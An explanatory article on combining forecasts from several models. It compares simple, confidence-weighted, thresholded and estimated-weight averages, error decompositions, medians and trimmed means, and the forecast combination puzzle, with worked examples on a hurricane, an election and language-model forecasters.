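# Simple, confidence-weighted and thresholded averaging of forecasts from several models

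## Three rules for combining forecasts and how their error is measured

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The forecasts may come from statistical models, physical simulations, language models or people. The quantity may be a number, such as next quarter's inflation, or a probability, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election. People acting on forecasts usually need a single figure, but the individual forecasts rarely match.

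For example, the US National Hurricane Center issues one official forecast every six hours for each active storm, giving its position and maximum wind at eight lead times between 12 and 120 hours, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*. The Center's forecasters can draw on dozens of models, some of which are combinations of others. *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, a list the Center updated in June 2026, includes one combination that takes the plain average of up to six track models and another that corrects and weights eleven components according to their past performance.

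Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, argued against keeping only the best forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the better forecast leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the variables. Working with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, they proposed weights based on each forecast's past errors. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea of combining estimates to Laplace in 1818, but most of the modern literature builds on Bates and Granger's paper. Later studies found the plain mean hard to beat, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, discuss as the "forecast combination puzzle".

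### The rules applied to one storm

Suppose three models forecast a storm's maximum wind speed two days ahead. Each also gives a standard deviation, which is roughly the size of error to expect. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Forecast (knots) | Stated standard deviation (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 10 |
| C | 120 | 20 |

An average of N forecasts, weighted or not, has the form

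$$\hat{y} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_N f_N, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_N = 1,$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast of model $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. If no weight is negative, the result always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest.

The simple average gives each of the N forecasts a weight of 1/N. In this example, the result is (90 + 100 + 120)/3 = 103.3 knots. The rule uses neither the models' track records nor their stated uncertainties, so it has no parameters to estimate or tune.

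A confidence-weighted average gives more weight to the models that report less uncertainty about the case at hand. The usual formula makes each weight proportional to one over the square of the stated standard deviation $s_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{1/s_i^2}{1/s_1^2 + \dots + 1/s_N^2}.$$

For A, B and C, the values of $1/s_i^2$ are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.0525. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 76%, 19% and 5%, which produce a combined forecast of 93.3 knots. Because the uncertainty is squared, a model with half the stated uncertainty of another gets four times the weight.

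The formula comes from a minimisation problem, which *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) works through for weights that change at every time step. If the errors are independent, the variance of the combined forecast is the sum of the terms $w_i^2 s_i^2$. Minimising that sum with weights that total one requires $w_i s_i^2$ to be the same for every model, so each weight must be proportional to $1/s_i^2$. The combined forecast for the storm would then have a standard deviation of 4.4 knots, against 7.6 for the simple average, but this result depends heavily on the stated figures being right and the errors being independent.

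There are other ways to turn confidence into weights. Dividing by $s_i$ instead of its square gives 97.1 knots. Forecasts of yes/no events often have no standard deviation, so the confidence must come from another source, such as a rating the model outputs with its answer.

A thresholded rule has a default and an exception. One version uses the simple average unless the most confident model, call it $j$, states a standard deviation at or below a set value $\tau$ (the threshold), in which case it uses that model alone:

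$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f_j & \text{if } s_j \le \tau \\ (f_1 + \dots + f_N)/N & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 6 knots, model A qualifies and the combined forecast is 90. Lowering the threshold to 4 knots leaves no qualifying model, so the forecast returns to 103.3. A threshold of zero effectively gives the simple average, while a very high one always selects the most confident model. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, a 2026 study of brain-scan software, compares that last method with simple averaging and confidence weighting, though its task is outlining a brain region rather than forecasting.

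So the same three forecasts yield 103.3, 93.3 or 90 knots, depending on the rule.

The thresholded rule can also change its answer abruptly when a model's stated standard deviation crosses the threshold. If A's goes from 5.9 to 6.1 knots, the combined forecast moves from 90 to 103.3, whereas the confidence-weighted average barely changes (94.2 to 94.4). The user has to choose the threshold, ideally on validation data, meaning past cases kept separate from those used for the final test.

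A thresholded rule can use a measure other than standard deviation to decide when to replace the average, and the replacement can be a new forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that produces ten forecasts for each yes/no question. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the forecasts, searches for information that might resolve them, and proposes an updated forecast with "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The system uses this update instead of the simple average of the ten forecasts only if the confidence is high.

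### Estimated weights and confidence weights

The weights that Bates and Granger proposed do not depend on how certain a model is today. They are estimated weights: one weight per model, computed from its errors on past cases and then applied to new ones. People often confuse them with confidence weights, understandably, since the standard formulas look the same. A common version, which *Ensemble Forecasting of Major Solar Flares* (2020) sets out for probability forecasts, is

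$$w_i = \frac{1/m_i}{1/m_1 + \dots + 1/m_N},$$

where $m_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s past squared errors. (Using the average instead of the sum makes no difference when all the models have forecast the same cases.) Put $s_i^2$ where $m_i$ stands and this is the confidence formula again. But $m_i$ comes from comparing old forecasts with outcomes, and $s_i$ comes from the model itself, before anyone knows the outcome.

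Suppose model A's squared errors over past storms averaged 400, and B's and C's averaged 100 each. The estimated weights are then 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and the combined forecast is 107.8 knots. Model A now has the smallest weight, although it had the largest in the confidence-weighted average.

If the three forecasts are the same for the next storm, but A's stated standard deviation is 20 knots and C's is 5, the confidence-weighted average rises from 93.3 to 114.8. The average with estimated weights stays at 107.8 because its weights come from past data, which have not changed.

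Estimated weights require a track record, preferably on the same cases for every model, and a new model has none. Confidence weights can include a new model immediately, but they use its stated uncertainty with no check that it is accurate.

There are many recipes for estimated weights. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) lists several, including weights by accuracy rank, weights inversely proportional to the root of the mean squared error (which would give 106 knots for the storm), and all the weight on whichever model has the best record. These recipes look at each model's errors separately. The original approach also uses the way the models' errors move together. In the general form that Wang and colleagues give, the weights are

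$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a table of the variances and covariances of the forecast errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the errors are uncorrelated and unbiased, this reduces to weighting by the inverse of each model's mean squared error. Language-model forecasters can get the same treatment: Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, learn one coefficient per model from past questions and apply it to new ones.

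Some schemes fall between the categories. Many forecasters recompute estimated weights as new outcomes arrive, but these weights still reflect the model's record and not its certainty about the present case. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses weights that change with the case, without asking forecasters how confident they are. The method gives less weight to a forecast that lies far from the consensus, and pulls the resulting weights towards ones based on past performance. Su, Guo and Zhang point out that a forecaster far from the consensus may know something the others do not.

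### Measuring the error

If the storm's wind turns out to be 100 knots, the simple average misses by 3.3 knots, the confidence-weighted average by 6.7 and the thresholded rule by 10. If the wind is 88 knots, the order reverses, with misses of 15.3, 5.3 and 2. A single case is almost no evidence of which rule is better, so comparisons use the average error over many cases.

The most common measure for numerical forecasts is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, where each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Errors of +2 and −4 knots give an MSE of (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 knots adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1 knot. The MSE is in squared units, so people often take its square root to get back to knots.

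For yes/no events, the same calculation gives the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Brier scores in older papers may be on a different scale. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern one. The paper's example of ten rain forecasts has a score of 0.19, which is 0.095 on the scale that recent work on language models uses.

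MSE has two parts. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Bias is the average error, sign included: the tendency to come out too high or too low. Error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias, and

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{error variance}.$$

Errors of +3 and +5 knots have a bias of +4 and a variance of 1, so the MSE is 16 + 1 = 17. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center's official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 were also biased, tending to place storms too far to the northeast or east-northeast. A forecaster who knows of a stable bias can subtract it. Random error is harder to remove, but averaging can help reduce it.

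### Why errors cancel

The error of an average forecast is the average of the individual errors, including their signs. Suppose the wind is 100 knots and we average only models A and C, whose errors are −10 and +20. Their simple average is 105 knots, an error of +5. That is a third of the average size of the two errors, 15 knots, because A's underestimate offsets part of C's overestimate.

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as they do here. Without bracketing, the errors do not offset each other. If the wind had been 80 knots, the errors would have been +10 and +40, and the average forecast would have missed by 25 knots, the same as the average miss of the two models. Its squared error would still have been lower than the models' average (625 against 850), because squaring gives large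 errors more weight and the average forecast avoids the larger miss. But model A alone would have done far better, with a squared error of 100.

Error correlation summarises how often two models' errors can offset each other in this way. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the errors rise and fall together across cases, after subtracting each model's bias. Suppose one model's errors on four cases are +2, −2, +2 and −2 knots. If a second model's errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the correlation is 1 and no errors offset each other. If they are −1, +1, −1 and +1, the correlation is −1 and the average is off by half a knot in every case. If they are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0 and the errors offset each other in half of the cases. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome in practice, because models tend to share data and methods.

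For any fixed set of weights, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$E\big[(w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_N e_N)^2\big] = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, E[e_i e_j],$$

where $e_i$ is model $i$'s error and $E$ denotes the long-run average. The terms with $i = j$ contain each model's own MSE. The rest contain the error that pairs of models share. As *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out, the shared part includes bias as well as correlation. This is easy to miss. Two models that both run 4 knots too high can have an error correlation of zero, and their average will still run 4 knots too high.

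### Calibration

None of these measures shows whether a model's stated certainty is reliable, which matters a good deal for the confidence-weighted average and for any threshold on confidence. A model is calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often, or by how much, it is wrong. Peng and colleagues give the standard illustration for probabilities, which is that about 70% of the events a calibrated model puts at 70% should happen. To measure miscalibration, they sort forecasts into ten bands of probability, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its band. For numerical forecasts, a model that states a standard deviation of 5 knots should have errors whose root mean square is about 5 knots, and it is overconfident if the figure is 15.

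A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. In Brier's ten cases it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which days would be wet. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, worse than the 0.095 for the actual forecasts.

Model A's past MSE of 400 means it typically missed by 20 knots, yet its error estimate for the present storm is 5 knots. The lower figure could be right if A's estimates are usually about 20 and this storm is easier to forecast. But if A's estimate was also 5 for all those past storms, it is overconfident by a factor of four, and its estimate for this storm should be 20. Using 20 in the formula would move the confidence-weighted average from 93.3 to 101.7 knots, and the thresholded rule, with its threshold at 6, would not switch to A.

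## The simple average: how much error it removes and when it beats the best model

In the storm example, the simple average of the three forecasts was 103.3 knots. If the wind turns out to be 100 knots, the squared error of that average is 11. The models' squared errors are 100, 0 and 400, which average 167. The difference, 156, equals the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 103.3.

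This is no coincidence. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the relationship for groups of neural networks, but the algebra holds for any forecasts:

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the simple average and $y$ the outcome. The first term on the right is the models' average squared error and the second is the spread.

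We can prove this by splitting each model's error into two parts, $f_i - y = (f_i - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - y)$, then squaring it and averaging over the models. The result is the spread, plus the squared error of the average, plus a cross term containing the mean of $f_i - \bar{f}$. The cross term is zero because the distances above and below the average cancel, making that mean zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) follows the same steps for unequal weights that sum to one.

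Since the spread cannot be negative, the simple average's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error. This holds for each case, and therefore for the MSE over many cases.

The spread also does not depend on the outcome. If the wind is 88 knots, the models' average squared error rises to 391 and the simple average's to 235, but the difference is still 156. So a user who has only the forecasts knows that the three models' average squared error will be at least 156, a root-mean-square miss of 12.5 knots, whatever the wind does. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed using the spread to pick training examples, choosing inputs on which the networks disagree most. Agreement is less informative, since three models that all forecast 100 knots may all be badly wrong.

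The identity compares the average with the typical model, which is fairly easy to beat. When the wind was 88 knots, model A was much closer than the average, missing by only 2 knots rather than 15.3.

More spread does not by itself make the average more accurate. Suppose C had forecast 150 knots instead of 120, with the wind at 100. The spread would more than quadruple, to 689, but the models' average squared error would rise even more, to 867, and the squared error of the simple average would go from 11 to 178. More spread helps only if the models' average squared error rises by less than the spread does. Krogh and Vedelsby had this problem when they tried to create disagreement on purpose. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, holding out different examples from each network. Holding out 40 examples per network gave about the same error as holding out none, and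 in other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that diversity should be traded off against the models' own errors, not maximised. They also complain that people wrongly cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work. In this form, it holds only for squared error with the arithmetic mean. Other measures of error have their own versions, often with a different kind of average, but when forecasts are scored only as right or wrong, the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose three models give an event probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10%, and it happens. Two of them were on the right side of 50%, but the average of all three, 43%, was not.

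### Why adding models stops helping

How much spread can a user expect? Take N unbiased models that are equally accurate, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose every pair has error correlation r. In the double sum for the MSE of a combination, each weight is now 1/N. There are N terms of $\sigma^2/N^2$ for the models' own errors and N(N − 1) terms of $r\sigma^2/N^2$ for the pairs, so

$$\text{MSE of the average} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

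As N grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. The floor is therefore $r\sigma^2$, and no number of additional models of the same kind gets below it. With each model's MSE set to 1, the average has these values:

| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

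Two models with a correlation of 0.5 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.9. Whatever the correlation, two models achieve half of the possible reduction, three achieve two thirds and ten achieve 90%. This fits Libby and Blashfield's (1978) finding, cited by Clemen, that most of the improvement comes from the first two or three forecasts. Clemen also cites Hogarth (1978), who recommended between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more if they differ more.

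The correlation leaves out shared bias, but the formula still works for biased models if r is the average product of two models' errors divided by the product of their root mean squared errors. This quantity might be called the overlap of the errors, and for unbiased models it equals the error correlation.

On yes/no questions, the models' errors usually overlap heavily. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of it, and averaging can help only by reducing the larger errors.

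Averaging can reach its error floor quickly, as a test with a language model shows. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.1 with web search ten times on each of 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no forecasting questions. The set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, and each group counted for half of the score. Averaging the ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.152 for a single run to 0.142, a 6.6% improvement.

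If the single run was typical of the ten, these scores imply an overlap of about 0.93 and a floor of about 0.141, so even a thousand runs would gain almost nothing more. Yuan and colleagues included the ten-run mean only as a baseline, because the AIA Forecaster paper had credited this kind of averaging with substantial gains in accuracy. They did not test whether its improvement over a single run was statistically significant. Their own method, a second model trained to reconcile forecasts on related questions, scored 0.138, but its lead over the ten-run mean was not significant.

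Combining yes/no answers given without probabilities also leaves some error, however many models are used, if their errors are correlated. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) assume that a shared difficulty affects all the models and calculate the error rate that remains when infinitely many are combined optimally. For models that are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 in the underlying difficulty, their formula gives about 12%. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to zero.

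### When the average beats the better model

Suppose there are two unbiased models. The better one has an error standard deviation of 1, the other of k, and the error correlation is r. The simple average has

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1 + k^2 + 2rk}{4}.$$

It beats the better model when this is below 1, which means $k^2 + 2rk - 3 < 0$. Solving the quadratic gives

$$k < -r + \sqrt{r^2 + 3}.$$

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better model as long as the worse model's RMSE is less than 1.73 times the better model's, which means its MSE is less than three times as large. This limit on the RMSE ratio falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9. At 0.9, averaging in a second model with an MSE 11% higher gives a worse forecast than the better model alone.

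If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, the simple average has an MSE of 0.91, which beats the better model's 1.0. If the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.5, the average has an MSE of 1.19, and the user would do better with the first model alone. Unequal weights could beat the better model in the second case, but not by much. The best weights, 86% and 14%, give an MSE of 0.96, and in practice the user would have to estimate them, which would lose some accuracy.

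All of this assumes that the user knows which model is better. Often they find out only afterwards, so without averaging they would have to pick a model on incomplete evidence and might pick the worse one. In the second pair, picking at random would give an expected MSE of (1 + 2.25)/2 ≈ 1.63, compared with 1.19 for the averaged forecast.

The early evidence for averaging came mostly from business and economic forecasting. Clemen reviewed more than 200 works in 1989 and reported that in many studies the simple average was the best method or nearly so. Clemen described the review as a catalogue of the literature and did not try to assess the quality of each study. The M-competition of 1982 was a more direct test, in which researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic time series. According to Wang and colleagues, the simple average outperformed the individual methods. It also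 outperformed the other combination tested, and both combinations did well on most types of series. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination ranked third for yearly series, so simple averages were still competitive but no longer the best.

*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compares two sets of daily probabilities of a Democratic win in 13 swing states in the 2020 US presidential election. One set came from a statistical model published by *The Economist* and the other from prices on the prediction market PredictIt. Over 216 days, the two were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market. The simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.1499, better than either.

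The identity gives a spread of 0.1531 − 0.1499 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between model and market. The overlap of their errors was about 0.96. With that much overlap, the condition requires the ratio of their root mean squared errors to be below about 1.02, and it was 1.005.

Across the 13 states, the average beat both the model and the market on 87 of the 216 days, including each of the last 26, because the two made their large errors in different states. No average can beat both forecasts for a single state on a single day. On the eve of the election, the model gave the Democrats a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, and they lost both. The market put their chances too low in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which they won fairly comfortably. The model scored 0.134 that day, the market 0.141 and the average 0.123.

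The sample is small despite covering 216 days. Sethi and colleagues warn that it has only 13 outcomes and that a few were very close. The Democrats won Wisconsin by fewer than 21,000 votes, after the model had given them a 97% chance there and the market about 68%. If they had lost the state, the eve-of-election scores would have been about 0.206 for the model, 0.169 for the market and 0.173 for the average, and the market alone would have had the best score.

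Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, used more questions, taken from 150 markets on the US exchange Kalshi at five points in each market's life. They collected forecasts from ten language models and compared their accuracy with that of the market price at the same moment. With web search, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 6.8% worse than the market's. Kimi-k2.5's was 21.4% worse, but the average of the two was only 4.1% worse, so averaging with a clearly weaker model still improved on the better one. The scores imply an overlap of about 0.83, which gives a limit of 1.09. The actual ratio was 1.07, below that limit, so the result fits the condition.

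However, no pair of language models beat the market. Some of the improvement may well be luck, because it comes from the best of the 45 possible pairs, judged on the same questions used to find it. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

They did not report an average of a language model and the market, which would have been a closer parallel to the election study. Under the condition, averaging Claude's forecasts with the market price would beat the market if the overlap of their errors were below 0.93. For Intellect-3, whose Brier score was 53% worse than the market's, the overlap would have to be below 0.60. Lee and colleagues found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's, but these figures cannot be used directly in the formula because they leave out each forecaster's average miss. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation but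 was still one of the weakest forecasters, so its difference from the market did not make up for its much lower accuracy.

### Choosing which models to average

Turkmen and colleagues prove that for yes/no answers, if models' errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. This can fail when errors are correlated. In their example, a group of models from different families, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered a medical exam question correctly, while a group consisting mostly of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong. This is one hand-picked question, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

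*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect across forecasts on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July 2025. The forecasters were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting. Each gathered evidence with the same kind of search system.

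The researchers then asked how best to divide five forecasts per question among the models. They scored the simple average of all 101 possible teams with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To see how much each model mattered, they compared this team with the best team that excluded that model.

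| Model left out | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but it mattered most because its probabilities differed more from those of the other leading models. Its errors therefore differed more too, since two forecasts 20 points apart on the same question have errors 20 points apart. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, so their low figures do not mean that the team could have done without both.

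The differences are small. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. A gain of 1.7 points is roughly what a forecaster gets from giving the true outcome 81% instead of 80%. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they picked the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They regard the ranking of the models as robust and the exact numbers as indicative, but with so few questions even the ranking could change. Still, the result fits the correlation floor, which implies that when several models are about equally accurate, the next forecast should come from the one least like the rest.

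### When the median or a trimmed mean is safer

A single absurd forecast can ruin the simple average. If a data error turns model C's forecast from 120 knots into 1,200, the average jumps from 103 to 463 knots. The median, or middle forecast, stays at 100.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops a set share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. A winsorised mean keeps the extreme forecasts but moves them in to the nearest remaining value. With three forecasts, doing either to one forecast at each end gives the median, so these methods are worth distinguishing from the median only in larger groups.

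This protection is most useful when many teams submit forecasts and nobody can check them all. In early 2021, researchers collecting COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland chose the median in advance as their main way of combining them. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* explains that they expected the median to better withstand occasional misguided forecasts, such as those caused by technical errors. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that a larger European project, which gathered forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries, began with the mean in March 2021 and switched to the median that July.

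The median is less accurate than the mean when there are no wild forecasts. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of a large group has an error variance about 57% higher than the mean's, because it makes less use of the forecasts away from the middle. The difference is much smaller when the models share most of their error, since neither method reduces the shared part. With ten models and an error correlation of 0.9, the median's MSE is less than 1% higher than the mean's.

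The median's squared error can also exceed the models' average squared error, which the identity rules out for the simple average. Suppose two models forecast 90 knots and one forecasts 120, and the wind is 120. The median, 90 knots, misses by 30, for a squared error of 900, while the models' average squared error is 600. The simple average, 100 knots, has a squared error of 400 because it gives some weight to the correct outlier.

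Studies that compare the mean and the median disagree. Wang and colleagues cite one that found no significant difference, one that favoured the mean and two that favoured the median. One of those two is Galton's 1907 study, in which the median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was within nine pounds of the truth. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed and largely dependent on the data. The case for trimmed and winsorised means is strongest when the forecasts vary a lot, according to work by Jose and Winkler that Wang and colleagues describe. When the forecasts are close together, all these methods give nearly the same answer.

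Trimming also requires a decision about how much to trim, which the simple average avoids. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) used past data to tune the amount for 90 forecasts of the size of possible losses on the FTSE 100 share index. For two of the five kinds of trimming it compared, the best amount was close to zero, so the result was almost the same as the simple average.

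## Why weights estimated from past errors often lose to equal weights

Giving more weight to models that have forecast better in the past often makes the combined forecast less accurate than weighting all models equally. This is puzzling because equal weights are one of the options, so the best weights must be at least as good. Bates and Granger noticed the problem in their 1969 paper. The economists Stock and Watson, who had combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries, named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

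Most explanations compare how much accuracy the best weights would gain over equal weights with how much is lost by having to estimate the best weights.

### The best weights for two models

Take two unbiased models whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation r. If model 1 has weight w and model 2 has the rest, the combination has

$$\text{MSE}(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)r\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

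This is a parabola in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight that Bates and Granger derived:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator, D, is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Using a weight $w$ instead of the best weight $w^*$ raises the MSE by $D(w - w^*)^2$, so the increase is very small for small errors in the weight but becomes large as they grow. If the models are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors.

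For the pair in the previous section with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the better model a weight of 0.84/1.24, or 0.68. The MSE is then 0.871, against 0.910 for equal weights and 1.0 for the better model alone. So the simple average achieves 70% of the possible improvement over the better model alone, and perfect weights would lower the MSE by only another 0.039.

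### What it costs to estimate them

Nobody knows the standard deviations and the correlation exactly, so the user has to estimate the weight from past cases. To see what this costs, write the combined error as $e_2 - w(e_2 - e_1)$. Choosing the w that would have given the lowest MSE on n past cases is then a regression of $e_2$ on $e_2 - e_1$, with w as the slope. If M is the lowest possible MSE, the usual formula for the sampling variance of a slope gives roughly $M/(nD)$. A wrong weight costs D times its squared distance from $w^*$, so the average cost is

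$$D \times \frac{M}{nD} = \frac{M}{n}.$$

In the example, estimating the weights from n past cases adds 0.871/n to the error. The best possible weights would reduce the error by 0.039 compared with equal weights, so estimated weights beat equal weights only when there are more than about 22 past cases.

| Past cases | Typical error in the weight | Expected MSE, estimated weights | MSE, equal weights |
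|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.958 | 0.910 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

For any pair of models, the break-even point is where the typical error in the estimated weight equals the distance between the best weight and one half. That distance is 0.18 in both cases, so if an estimate is likely to be off by more than 0.18, a weight of one half will do better.

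With m models there are m − 1 weights to estimate, because the weights must sum to one. Estimating them from n past cases raises the MSE by about (m − 1)M/n, where M is the lowest possible MSE. For seven models and 100 past cases, the increase is about 6% of M.

The calculation assumes that the models are unbiased, that their accuracy and error correlations do not change, and that errors are independent from one case to the next. It is also a large-sample approximation. If the errors are normally distributed, the exact error added by estimating the weights for two models is M/(n − 2), which moves the break-even point to about 24 cases. For m models it is (m − 1)M/(n − m), which becomes very large when there are nearly as many models as past cases.

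Collecting twenty-two cases takes five and a half years for someone forecasting quarterly GDP, but someone pooling language-model forecasts can score the models on many resolved questions at once.

### Does estimation error explain the puzzle?

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argued that error in estimating the weights explains why equal weights often win. They supported this with a simulation and a reanalysis of data from Stock and Watson's 2003 study of how forecasts based on leading indicators performed in the 2001 US recession. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example was too small to matter in practice, which leaves only a small difference to explain.

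*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) followed the design of one of Smith and Wallis's simulations and reported where the error came from. The researchers generated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before that. The researchers estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each set of coefficients.

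When both coefficients were 0.4, the two forecasts were about equally accurate and the best weight was close to one half. Equal weights had an error variance of 1.032, against 1.067 for the estimated optimal weights. Randomness in the estimated weight accounted for 0.038 of the 1.067. The 30 observations yield 28 past errors, for which the formula above gives 0.036 or 0.037, so the approximation works well here.

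With coefficients of 0.5 and −0.8, one forecast was much better than the other, and this time estimated weights did better than equal weights (1.672 against 1.772). Estimating the weights still added error, but the possible gain from unequal weights was larger.

Claeskens and colleagues also point out that estimating the weights can introduce bias, even if every model is unbiased. Suppose the outcome averages 100. Model 2 always forecasts 100, while model 1 forecasts 96 or 104 equally often. If the estimated weight on model 1 is 0.7 when it forecasts 104 and 0.3 when it forecasts 96, the combined forecasts are 102.8 and 98.8, which average 100.8. Weights and forecasts can be correlated in this way because people often use the same data to fit the models and to estimate the weights. In the simulations, though, the squared bias was negligible in every case, and nearly all the added error came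 from the extra variance.

### Why there is so little to gain

If good weights cut the MSE by a third, they would still beat equal weights after estimation error added a few percent. Estimation error therefore explains why estimated weights often lose only if the possible gain is also small, and there are good reasons to expect that it is.

*Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) splits each model's error into an unforeseeable shock shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. The shared shock adds the same amount to every variance and covariance. This amount cancels in the formula for $w^*$, so the best weights do not change, and neither does the absolute gain from using them. But the error added by estimating the weights increases, because it is proportional to the total MSE.

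If our two models also share an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 3, the best weight on model 1 is still 0.68 and the gain is still 0.039, but that gain is now only 1% of the MSE. Estimating the weight from n past cases adds 3.871/n to the MSE, so it now takes 99 past cases to break even with equal weights, up from 22.

Elliott tested this with three simulated forecasts, one of which was much more accurate than the others apart from the shock they all shared. The best weights were far from equal, at 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The simulation estimated the first set of weights from 40 past cases and updated them over another 40.

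| Standard deviation of the shared shock | Extra MSE from averaging instead of estimating | How often a test rejected equal weights |
|---|---|---|
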